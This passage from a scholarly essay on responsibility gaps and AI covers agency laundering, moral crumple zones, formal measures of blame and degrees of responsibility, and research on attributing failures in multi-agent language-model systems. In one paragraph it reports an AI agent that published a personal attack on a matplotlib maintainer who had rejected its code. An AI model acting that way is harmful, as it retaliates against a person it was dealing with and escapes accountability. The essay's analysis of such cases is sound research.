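### Hiding behind the machine

Danaher's proposal could also give people an excuse to avoid answering for their own decisions. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) gives the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject but is afraid of angering the colleagues who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of people who already want to abolish it, then tells everyone that the committee made the decision.

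Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, after money laundering. On their definition, someone launders their agency if they:

- are morally responsible for some matter;
- give another person or process a part in causing what happens;
- present that person or process as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable;
- thereby obscure their own part in it; and
- as a result, fail to account properly for what happens.

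The final condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Suppose another chair knows that most potential committee members would abolish the subject, but appoints a committee anyway out of a sincere belief in democracy. This chair owes colleagues an explanation only for appointing the committee, and can give an honest one.

Software can be used in the same way as the hand-picked committee. In 2017 journalists at ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system let them target people in a category called "Jew hater" and suggested more categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles. Rubel and colleagues consider this a clear case of laundering, since Facebook had chosen to sell advertising this way and profited from it.

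Danaher can easily condemn Facebook, because deciding whether to sell advertisements aimed at antisemites is not a tragic choice. For tragic choices, he argues that nobody ought to bear the responsibility, so there is nothing of value to launder. He also wants people to discuss openly, before delegating a choice, whether it is tragic and whether a machine should make it.

His first reply works better for blame than for explanations. A family may accept that nobody deserves blame for a death and still want to know why another patient came first. We can therefore welcome a culpability gap without welcoming an accountability gap. Danaher's call for open discussion suggests he partly agrees, but he also thinks an opaque system is sometimes better because it spares people from confronting every trade-off. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that we delegate only when we are confident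 the system handles the trade-offs properly.

### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, described the opposite danger, which she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

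The Uber operator partly fits this description. She was in a position to prevent the crash, so she may deserve some of the blame. But she did not design the car or decide to test it on public roads. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that blaming a driver can be unfair if nobody has properly studied whether drivers can do what the system requires and trained them to do it.

Danaher uses Elish's idea to support his own view, since people who rush to fill a responsibility gap may blame someone who does not deserve it. But the idea also creates a difficulty for him, because declaring that nobody is responsible does not remove the desire to punish, and there is often a person near the machine whom people can blame. If a hospital lets a program choose between patients, and a nurse has to announce the result, the family of a patient who was not chosen may well blame the nurse. Delegation would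 then have moved the burden from the hospital's managers to someone with less power and no say in the decision. To prevent this, the managers would at least have to admit publicly that they chose to use the program and explain why.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Goetze proposes that people can have a duty to answer for a harm even if they do not deserve blame for it. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

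Goetze calls the parents' connection to the act moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another person's or thing's begins. The child acted independently, but the parents had helped shape how the child behaves. Entanglement can also involve one's own past. A careful truck driver who kills a child is not to blame, but we still expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander would and to want to make amends.

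Software developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when the training is finished. They are also often in the best position to anticipate and correct problems. Goetze thinks that if an autonomous drone kills an innocent girl, its developers should apologise, help her family understand what happened, and either improve the system or stop working on such weapons. The soldiers and politicians who authorised its use have similar duties, including compensation where possible. This would partly close the accountability and active responsibility gaps but leave the culpability gap open.

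This account seems to give the wrong answer about how much each person owes. Goetze holds that the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which is why parents usually owe more for their children's behaviour than citizens owe for their country's. By that standard, an engineer who lives for her work would owe the girl's family more than a colleague who did the same job for the salary. Goetze could answer that the professional role creates the duty, whatever an engineer feels about it. But this would bring the proposal closer to the professional codes of conduct that Goetze criticises for not explaining why engineers in particular should answer for the harm.

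The duty could also fall on the wrong people. If managers rush out a product against their engineers' advice, asking the engineers to apologise for it may turn them into another moral crumple zone. Danaher's warning against taking on more responsibility than one deserves applies here, though he was not writing about Goetze.

### When nobody can be found

People can take responsibility only if others know who they are, or if they come forward. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets language models carry out long tasks with little supervision, and had a blog and other accounts under a human-sounding identity. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it.

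Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the OpenClaw case to illustrate their claim that some combinations of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible. They began with 15 academic papers, then reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals that they had conducted for a broader project on accountability. Thirteen interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a sociotechnical one, which considers the technology together with the people and organisations around it. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the team discussed disagreements. They identified 20 conditions that can prevent accountability, each with a question for checking whether it is present, and found 17 of them in the OpenClaw case.

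In 20 passages, interviewees described or showed a lack of contact with the standards that are supposed to govern AI work, a problem the papers had missed. This is an active responsibility gap, and it can exist long before anything goes wrong. Companies that avoid accountability by presenting AI as inevitable or too complex to govern came up in 27 passages in the papers and only four in the interviews. These counts do not measure how common either problem is, which the original interviews were not designed to study.

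The score of 17 out of 20 is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the questions are about whether the AI system is a legal person or can experience consequences. The answer would be no for any current system, however well people managed it. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the score.

They also concede that people could remove most of the conditions by changing rules or incentives, or sometimes just by making clear who is in charge. If OpenClaw agents had to display their operators' names, the maintainer would have known whom to ask for an explanation. The rest can't be removed because the software lacks certain abilities, such as feeling remorse, but this shows only that we cannot hold the software accountable.

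## Measuring how much blame each agent bears

Several agents may share the blame for one harm, as the operator, Uber and the state of Arizona perhaps do for the death in Tempe. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and several co-authors have proposed ways to calculate how much blame each agent deserves. All of these methods start from a causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others.

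### Causes in a causal model

A model of John's button and the treadmill has two variables. B is 1 if John presses the button and 0 if he does not, and T is 1 if the treadmill starts and 0 if it does not. The only equation is T = B. Factors outside the model, such as how dark the room is, determine whether John presses the button. In fact he does, so B = 1 and T = 1.

To work out what would have happened if John had not pressed the button, we set B to 0, ignore whatever normally determines it, and solve the equation again. This gives T = 0, so the treadmill would have stayed still. The equation works in only one direction. If someone had unplugged the treadmill, we would set T to 0, but B would still be 1, because unplugging the treadmill does not affect whether John presses the button.

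By the simplest test, something causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. John's act passes, but the test gives the wrong answer when an outcome has more causes than it needs. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of Mr. B, who wins an election 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so the test implies that nobody's vote caused it. They also discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so the test implies that Suzy did not cause the bottle to shatter.

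Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this problem in 2001 by allowing some other facts to change first. Suppose five of Mr. B's voters had voted for his opponent. Mr. B would still have won 6–5, but he would have lost if any one of his remaining voters had also switched, so each vote counts as a cause of the 11–0 victory. Similarly, Suzy's throw would have been decisive if Billy had not thrown.

This seems to make Billy's throw a cause too, since it would have been decisive if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl avoid this by adding a condition about what actually happened between the candidate cause and the outcome. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, his throw makes no difference. But this works only if the model has separate variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. If the model includes only the two throws and the shattering, Billy's throw still counts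 as a cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern use this definition to measure an agent's degree of responsibility. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's act decisive. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), or 0 if the act was not a cause.

If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his voters is decisive, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If he wins 8–3, two others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each has degree 1/3. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch, so each has degree 1/6. Anyone who voted against him has degree 0.

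These degrees need not add up to one. They add up to 6 after the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together and either rock alone would have broken it, each child has degree 1/2. If it took both rocks to break the bottle, each child has degree 1, since either could have prevented this by not throwing.

American tort law does not always follow the first of these answers. Chockler and Halpern mention a standard principle that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If the bottle was worth $100 and Billy has no money, its owner may be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy.

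The measure does better as a description of how people judge group failures. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which people judged how responsible each member of a group was for the group's result in a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than either the simple test or a rule based only on how far each player's count was from the right number.

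Being decisive is only one thing that people might mean by responsibility. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, although each of them could reasonably say that others voted for the winner too. Chockler and Halpern concede this and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Chockler and Halpern also worry about contributions of different sizes. Suppose a porch can hold 999 pounds. Someone leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on it, a second person adds 100, and the porch gives way. They give both people degree 1/2 and suggest weighting each act by its size. But their definition gives both people degree 1, because the porch would have held if either load had been missing, and the weights do not change this. The weights would help if the porch could hold only 99 pounds. Either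 load would then have been enough to break it, and the degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1/2 each.

### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, given its beliefs before acting. To calculate it, we work out the degree of responsibility in each situation the agent thought possible, then average these degrees, weighting each by how likely the agent thought that situation was.

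Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. Each marksman thought there was one chance in ten that his rifle was live, so each has degree of blame 1/10. If the man with the live bullets had been certain he was firing blanks, his degree of blame would have been 0.

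We can also measure blame using beliefs held after the event. In an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs the neighbour an expected $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 1/3, because 10 out of every 30 such colds would not have happened without the spraying. The farmer's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

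Neither measure accounts for the agent's alternatives or their downsides. Chockler and Halpern note that President Truman was certainly responsible to some degree for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging him morally also requires looking at his alternatives.

### The cost of doing better

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives. They compare the act a that the agent chose with each alternative a′:

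blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The parts of the formula work as follows:

- δ is how much likelier the harm was under a than under a′, or 0 if a′ was no better.
- c is the expected cost of an act to the agent, including effort, time, danger and emotional strain.
- max(c(a′) − c(a), 0) is the extra cost of the alternative. It is 0 if the alternative was cheaper, so a cheap alternative removes the excuse but adds no further blame.
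- N sets how far cost excuses the agent. It must be greater than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less cost matters.

The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest number that any alternative gives.

Suppose a company believes its delivery robot has a 10% chance of injuring someone in its first year. Another month of testing would reduce this to 2% at a cost of 20 units, and cancelling the robot would reduce it to zero at a cost of 90. The company releases the robot immediately, which costs nothing extra.

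| Alternative | δ | Extra cost | Blameworthiness if N = 100 | Blameworthiness if N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for another month | 0.08 | 20 | 0.064 | 0.078 |
| Cancel the robot | 0.10 | 90 | 0.010 | 0.091 |

When N is 100, the company's degree of blame is 0.064, for omitting the month of tests. When N is 1,000, its degree of blame is 0.091, for releasing the robot at all. N therefore affects what the company is to blame for as well as how much.

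Cost matters most when the alternative requires a great sacrifice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Here δ is 1, its highest possible value, but few people would blame Bob. The formula also assigns him little blame if N is only slightly larger than the cost of his death.

The formula also treats each harm separately. Suppose six people will die if no one acts, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80% chance of survival but wouldn't help the other five. A person who doesn't pull it has a degree of blame of 0 for those five deaths and, if pulling it has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

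Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to measure blame using the probabilities an agent ought to have assigned instead of the ones he did. A drunk driver may believe that an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not know about a side effect described in literature he did not read. Using their actual beliefs would excuse them both. The same approach handles John's unread booklet, but someone still has to decide what he should have known.

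The degree of blame also depends on how we describe the harm. The robot company can see that testing makes an injury less likely, but the chance of hitting one particular cyclist on one particular corner is tiny whether the company tests or not, so δ for that cyclist's injury is almost 0. Matthias and his critics disagreed about whether a maker must foresee the particular accident or only that kind of accident. Whoever applies the formula has to settle this when choosing the outcome.

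Blameworthiness in this sense is assessed from the moment of choice, so two companies that take the same risk are equally blameworthy even if only one company's robot hurts someone. Whether an act caused the harm is a separate question. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people also separate the two. People's judgements of how wrong an act was depend mainly on what the person who acted believed and intended, but their judgements of punishment also depend on what happened.

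Frankfurt's example remains a difficult case for this measure. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Jones poisons Smith, but Black stands ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if Jones does not poison him. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died anyway, so Jones's degree of blame is 0 even though he killed Smith on purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, but reply that nobody could be certain of Black's success in real life, and that Jones's degree of blame rises as that certainty falls. They also treat intention and causation as separate parts of moral responsibility, so a degree of 0 does not fully clear Jones.

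### A hundred fishermen

The formula works less well for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that ten others will overfish anyway, so they all overfish and the fish die.

One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. If he believes that each of the others has a one in five chance of overfishing, independently of the rest, then his δ, the probability that exactly nine do so, is about 0.0017. If he believes the chance is one in two, his δ is less than 10⁻¹⁷.

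All 100 fishermen therefore have almost no blame for a disaster they could easily have prevented together. Replacing their beliefs with more reasonable ones would not fix this, since each fisherman correctly predicted what the others would do. Chockler and Halpern's older measure gives each fisherman a slightly higher score, 1/91, because 90 of the others would have to stop overfishing before his own choice became decisive.

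Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blameworthiness of the whole group. Their formula has the same form as the earlier one, but it compares what was likely to happen with what would have been likely if the group had coordinated, rather than comparing two acts. The formula's cost now includes that of coordinating. The fishermen might have installed sensors to see who was overfishing, or persuaded politicians to limit the catch. If no two of them spoke the same language, the cost of coordinating might have been so high that the group bears almost no blame.

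Suppose the fish had a 99% chance of dying out, and a system of sensors and fines would have reduced that chance to 19% at a cost of a tenth of N. The group's blameworthiness relative to that plan is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This depends on whether the fishermen could have installed the sensors and at what cost, not on whether they would have wanted to pay for them.

The same calculation works for any smaller group of fishermen. Perhaps twenty of them own most of the boats and could have imposed the fines without help. Friedenberg and Halpern require that adding members never lowers a group's blameworthiness, because a larger group can always leave the work to some of its members.

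### Dividing the blame

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the benefits of cooperation. If the members join the group one at a time, each adds some amount to the group's total blame. A member's share is the average amount they add across every possible order of joining.

Suppose Ada's blameworthiness alone is 0.2, Ben's alone is 0.1, and their joint blameworthiness is 0.8. If Ada joins first, she receives 0.2 and Ben receives the remaining 0.6. If Ben joins first, he receives 0.1 and Ada receives 0.7. The averages are 0.45 for Ada and 0.35 for Ben, which add up to 0.8. Each keeps what they had alone, and they split the extra 0.5 that comes from what they could have done together equally between them.

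In 1985 H. Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only method of division with three properties. In Friedenberg and Halpern's version, they are:

- Efficiency: the members' degrees add up to the degree of the whole group.
- Symmetry: an agent's degree does not depend on the agent's name.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, the agent's degree is at least as high in the first situation.

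If all 100 fishermen are alike, each receives a hundredth of the group's blame of 0.72, or 0.0072. These shares are still very small, but they now add up to the group's blame.

Efficiency also rules out some collective gaps. If a group could have made a harm less likely at an acceptable cost, its members' degrees of blame add up to more than zero, so at least one member bears some blame. The salsa dancers could have agreed on a colour with a few messages, so the group's degree of blame would be high, and each dancer would receive part of it. There seemed to be a gap only because the earlier definition required one dancer to be able to prevent the mismatch alone.

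The method does not close agency gaps. If Ben is a computer program, the formula assigns 0.35 of the blame to something that is not a moral agent, and it does not transfer that blame to the program's owner or maker.

### Choosing the numbers

To calculate blame, we have to choose a value for N, a cost for each possible act, and a set of beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern's definition works with any choice. They show how much the choice matters using the example of a seven-person committee voting on a bill that needs four votes to pass. All seven agree that the bill should pass, but five vote against it for outside reasons, such as their constituents' opinions, and it fails.

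The first member believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that each member who put pressure on the committee would raise everyone's chance by five percentage points, at a cost of 100. Changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. The other members held slightly different views.

| Member | Difference from the first member | Blame of the group | Blame of the member |
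|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her own vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure raises the chances by three points instead of five | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5 | The others had only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Most of these results seem sensible. The second member has more blame than the first because she could have changed her vote more easily. The third result is less obvious. If pressure works less well, the group could have done less to change the outcome, so its blame falls. But her own vote then matters more, so her blame rises.

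For the group in the first row, if all seven members applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would rise by 0.453 at a total cost of 700. The group's published blame of 0.390 fits N = 5,000, since 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390. If N were 50,000, the group's blame would be 0.447, and nothing about the committee shows which value of N is right.

Each row also uses a different member's beliefs and costs, and the groups' degrees range from 0.157 to 0.560. Efficiency holds only within a row, so if we judge every member by her own beliefs, as seems fair, the individual degrees need not add up to any particular total. To make them add up, we have to choose one set of beliefs and costs for everyone.

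Some people would object that a group's blame cannot be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so we cannot say how much of it came from the carrots. On this view, a group can be to blame without each member deserving a particular share, so it is a mistake to require efficiency.

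A more practical worry is that efficiency dilutes blame too easily. Suppose ten people plan a murder that any one of them could have stopped by refusing to take part. If the group's blameworthiness is 1 and the members are alike, each receives 0.1. If the murder had required twenty people, each would receive 0.05, although each could still have saved the victim. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each murderer degree 1 in both cases, which seems closer to what most people think.

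The Shapley value may be more suitable for dividing a bill. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all the damages from one wrongdoer, who can then try to recover some of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that degrees of blameworthiness may matter at this second stage, where the payments must add up to a fixed total.

They also concede that their definition leaves out legal norms. A committee member who breaks the rules can receive the same degree of blame as one who follows them if their acts had the same effects and costs. Accident investigators usually want to know who broke which rule, and recent work on failures among AI agents has started to include this.

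### Looking for one culprit

A group of AI agents can produce a long record of messages before a task fails. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can read such records and identify the agent that caused the failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 records of failures from 127 systems. A mistake counts as decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed. If there are several decisive mistakes, the researchers blame only the earliest.

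Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding these mistakes, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases they labelled. They reached a consensus through discussion. The language models did much worse. When a model read the whole record at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average. Reading one step at a time was the best method for finding the exact step, but it succeeded only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

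Newer methods have improved on this. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how a mistake spreads from one agent to the next. Its method found the right agent in 74.1% of the records from a hand-designed system and 66.7% of those from systems assembled by an algorithm, and the exact step in 32.8% and 50.0% respectively. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports finding the exact step 88.5% of the time, but on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, and after training on labelled failures. Each run in that benchmark contains a single planted error, so there was always one source of failure to find.

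Several agents may be to blame for a real failure, or none may be. If two agents each make a mistake that would have ruined the task on its own, correcting only one would not save the task, so neither mistake is decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition. The same problem arises in the 11–0 election.

### Replaying an accident

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, published in August, apply Chockler and Halpern's idea to groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. In their system, which is also called Audita, every participant signs each message and lists the earlier messages that led to it. The signatures go into a shared record that nobody can alter without leaving traces. After an accident, an investigation has four stages:

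1. Someone specifies the harm, such as a robot coming too close to a worker.
2. The software discards messages whose effects never reached the harm. This deals with cases like Billy's rock.
3. It looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages that made the difference, and grades their senders by Chockler and Halpern's rule. If either of two commands would have been enough, each sender gets 1/2. Failing to send a required message, such as an order to halt, also counts.
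4. It replays the events without those messages to check that the harm disappears or becomes less likely.

The result has four parts, taken from the law of negligence. Duty is what each participant was supposed to do, and breach is whether they failed to do it. Causation is the grade from the replay, and harm is how bad the outcome was. Under Audita, a participant is culpable only if both breach and causation are present. A supervisor who ignored a safety rule is therefore in breach, but is not culpable for the injury if following the rule would have made no difference.

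Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner passed each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and measured how far the degrees of responsibility assigned by each method were from the correct ones. A language model that read the record and named one culprit had an average error of 0.589. A method based on the Shapley value had an error of 0.223, and Audita had 0.170. A version of Audita without access to the answers to the problems had a slightly lower error of 0.159.

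In 138 of the 145 failures, the correct verdict was that a solver and the aggregator were jointly to blame, so no method that names only one culprit could have been fully right about them. That count depended on Du and Chen's rules, which gave the aggregator a duty to combine the answers in a certain way and treated it as a joint cause whenever fulfilling that duty would have prevented the failure. They also defined the correct degrees using Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gave Audita an advantage over methods designed to measure something else. Even so, the Shapley method did better with the smallest language model they tried. Its error was 0.041, compared with 0.111 for Audita.

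Du and Chen then built a benchmark called CulpaBench from simulated factory accidents, based on 42 public reports of accidents involving robots. Audita made no errors on any of the benchmark's five main types of accident. However, they worked out the correct answers by rerunning the simulations, much as Audita does, so the result shows that the software calculates what they intended, but not that this is the right way to assign blame.

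In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita never blamed anyone. The language models named a culprit every time, even though their instructions explicitly allowed them to answer "none". An organisation that relied on a language model to investigate accidents might therefore never discover a responsibility gap, and would blame somebody innocent instead. In another test, a worker was hurt because a supervisor had failed to order a halt. The language models often blamed a participant who had done nothing wrong, unless their instructions listed the supervisor as a possible culprit.

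Separating breach from causation also protects participants from being framed. Suppose a malicious agent sends a harmful command only if it first receives a routine message from an innocent one. The harm would not have happened without the routine message, so the innocent agent is a cause. In 600 tests of such attacks, Audita gave the innocent agent the highest degree of causation every time but never found it culpable, because it had not breached any duty.

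The results depend on the assumptions that investigators can rerun the system exactly, all communication goes through the record, and nobody steals another participant's signing key. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the communication outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but still blamed no one wrongly. Audita also cannot replay old records. On the original Who&When records, a simplified version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than language models using the earlier methods.

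Exact replay is hard to achieve and to verify. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 moments from a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restarted the task five times from each one and compared the results with the original run. The five replays always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. These differences didn't change the final result of the task, but an investigator who had compared only the replays with each other would have wrongly concluded that they matched the original run.

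Even with perfect replays, the verdict depends on which duties people have written down. When Du and Chen kept the events the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They also prove that when agents can make honest mistakes, no standard of this kind can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm. If a solver follows all its duties, reasons consistently and still gives a wrong answer that injures someone, Audita classifies the solver as having caused the injury but not as culpable, so nobody is culpable unless another participant breached a duty.

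## When no single agent could have prevented the outcome

Friedenberg and Halpern's method gives every member of a group a share of the blame, however small. Most theorems about collective gaps instead use a yes-or-no test: an agent is counterfactually responsible if it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The salsa dancers' mismatch was a gap by this standard because no single dancer could guarantee that the costumes would match.

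### Working backwards

Naumov and Tao draw a decision as a tree that branches wherever an agent has to choose. Every path ends in one of two outcomes, Yes or No. An agent is counterfactually responsible for the outcome of a path if, at some point along it, the agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed the other outcome.

We can find these strategies by starting at the ends of the tree and working backwards. To find the points from which an agent could have guaranteed No:

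1. Mark every end point where the outcome is No.
2. Mark an earlier point if the agent has a move there that leads only to marked points, whatever the others do. If the choice there belongs entirely to other people, mark the point only if every branch leads to a marked point.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark.

If the path to a Yes passed through a marked point before it ended, the agent is responsible for that Yes.

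Naumov and Tao apply this to the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can order a launch. Two officers at the launch site must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.

Suppose the missiles launch. Either officer could have prevented this by not turning a key, and the President could have prevented it by not giving the order. All three are therefore responsible, and each is fully responsible because the definition does not allow for degrees of responsibility.

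Suppose that an enemy attacks, the President orders a retaliatory launch, and one officer refuses to turn the key. To find who is responsible for the failure, we look for someone who could have guaranteed a launch. The President could not, because the officers might disobey. The officer who refused could not either, because the other officer might also have refused. Nobody is responsible, even though the missiles would have launched if the officer who refused had turned the key.

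If the President never gives the order, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch in that case either. The procedure gives three people a veto, which lets each of them prevent a launch but not bring one about alone. Each is therefore responsible for any launch, but none is responsible for a failure to launch.

### The dean and the committee

A dean must make an unpopular decision. She can say Yes or No, or hand the question to a committee of three academics, who decide by majority vote on paper ballots. Naumov and Tao remark that university administrators often prefer to delegate such decisions.

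No committee member is ever responsible for the result, because one vote out of three cannot guarantee either outcome. An earlier paper, *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019), extended blame to coalitions that had a joint strategy to prevent an outcome. Any two committee members form such a coalition, but this does not make either of them individually responsible.

The dean is responsible whatever happens. Even if the committee votes unanimously for Yes, she could have said No at the start. Delegating the decision therefore does not remove her responsibility, though the department chair who uses a committee to hide his own agency hopes it will remove his.

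Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a point in the tree if the agent can guarantee Yes from there and can also guarantee No. The dean is a dictator at the start. A process is an elected dictatorship if every path through it passes a point where somebody is a dictator, though not necessarily the same person on each path. If a manager assigns each application to one of five case workers, who then decides it alone, the process is an elected dictatorship with five possible dictators.

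Gaps can occur even when some paths have a dictator. In a US Senate with only two members, a Republican and a Democrat, the Vice President would break ties. If the senators disagree, the Vice President becomes a dictator and is responsible for the result. But if both vote Yes, neither senator could have guaranteed a No, because switching to No would only have produced a tie and left the decision to the Vice President. The Vice President did not get to vote, so nobody is responsible.

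### Why a gap-free decision needs a dictator

Naumov and Tao prove that a process with two outcomes is gap-free exactly when it is an elected dictatorship, provided everyone knows what has happened so far. One half of the proof is easy. A dictator on the path could have guaranteed either outcome, including the one that did not happen, and is therefore responsible.

The other half shows that a gap-free process must have a dictator on every path. Every path has a first point where some agent, say Maria, can guarantee one of the outcomes, say Yes. Otherwise, nobody would be responsible at the end of the path. If Maria can also guarantee No from that point, she is a dictator.

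Suppose Maria can guarantee Yes but not No. She can make a move that keeps Yes guaranteed however the others respond. At least one of their responses must leave her unable to guarantee No, because otherwise she could have guaranteed No by making that move. We can repeat this step until the process ends, with Maria always able to guarantee Yes and never able to guarantee No, so the outcome is Yes.

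Nobody is responsible for this Yes:

- Maria could never have guaranteed No.
- From the stopping point onwards, nobody else could have guaranteed No while Maria could guarantee Yes.
- Before the stopping point, nobody could guarantee anything.

This contradicts the assumption that the process was gap-free, so Maria must have been a dictator after all.

The theorem implies that sharing power conflicts with having a responsible individual for every outcome. A jury or parliament that decides by a simple vote will have responsibility gaps unless somebody can overrule it or decide in its place.

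However, it covers only decisions with two outcomes. Suppose one manager strikes a name from a shortlist of three candidates, and another picks one of the remaining two. The first manager could have prevented any particular candidate from getting the job, so there is never a gap, even though neither manager can choose freely among all three.

### Being responsible for part of an outcome

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reached a different result about dictators, using a weaker test of responsibility that does not require that anyone could have guaranteed a different outcome. Under this test, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act helped to cause it and another available act would have been less likely to do so.

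By this test, a committee member who votes Yes is normally responsible when Yes wins, since a No vote could not have contributed to that result. Gaps can still arise, as when two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether they mean Grand Central Station or Café Central, and go to different places. If both places seemed equally likely, neither friend had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

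The weaker test also allows people to be responsible for different features of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. Suppose a hiring committee is split equally between three candidates, Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Alice and Ben both work on social choice theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for it hiring a man, but not a social choice theorist, and the chair is responsible for both.

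Braham and van Hees prove that if a process with at least three outcomes has no gaps and no fragmentation, it must have a dictator, someone who can force any outcome from the start. The result applies to a much wider range of processes, including chains of decisions, than the committees voting on several criteria to which Naumov and Tao say it is limited. The third outcome is necessary because a majority vote between two options has no dictator, yet everyone on the winning side is normally responsible for the same thing.

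Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation over dictators or gaps, because they think dictators concentrate too much power and gaps let culpable managers escape. But fragmentation forces us to compare responsibility for different things, such as hiring a man and hiring a theorist. It can also separate what people are responsible for from what they value. In Florida in 2000, people who voted for Ralph Nader could have reduced their chance of contributing to George W. Bush's victory by voting for Al Gore. They are therefore responsible for Bush's victory, although most of them strongly opposed him.

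### A vote that nobody wanted

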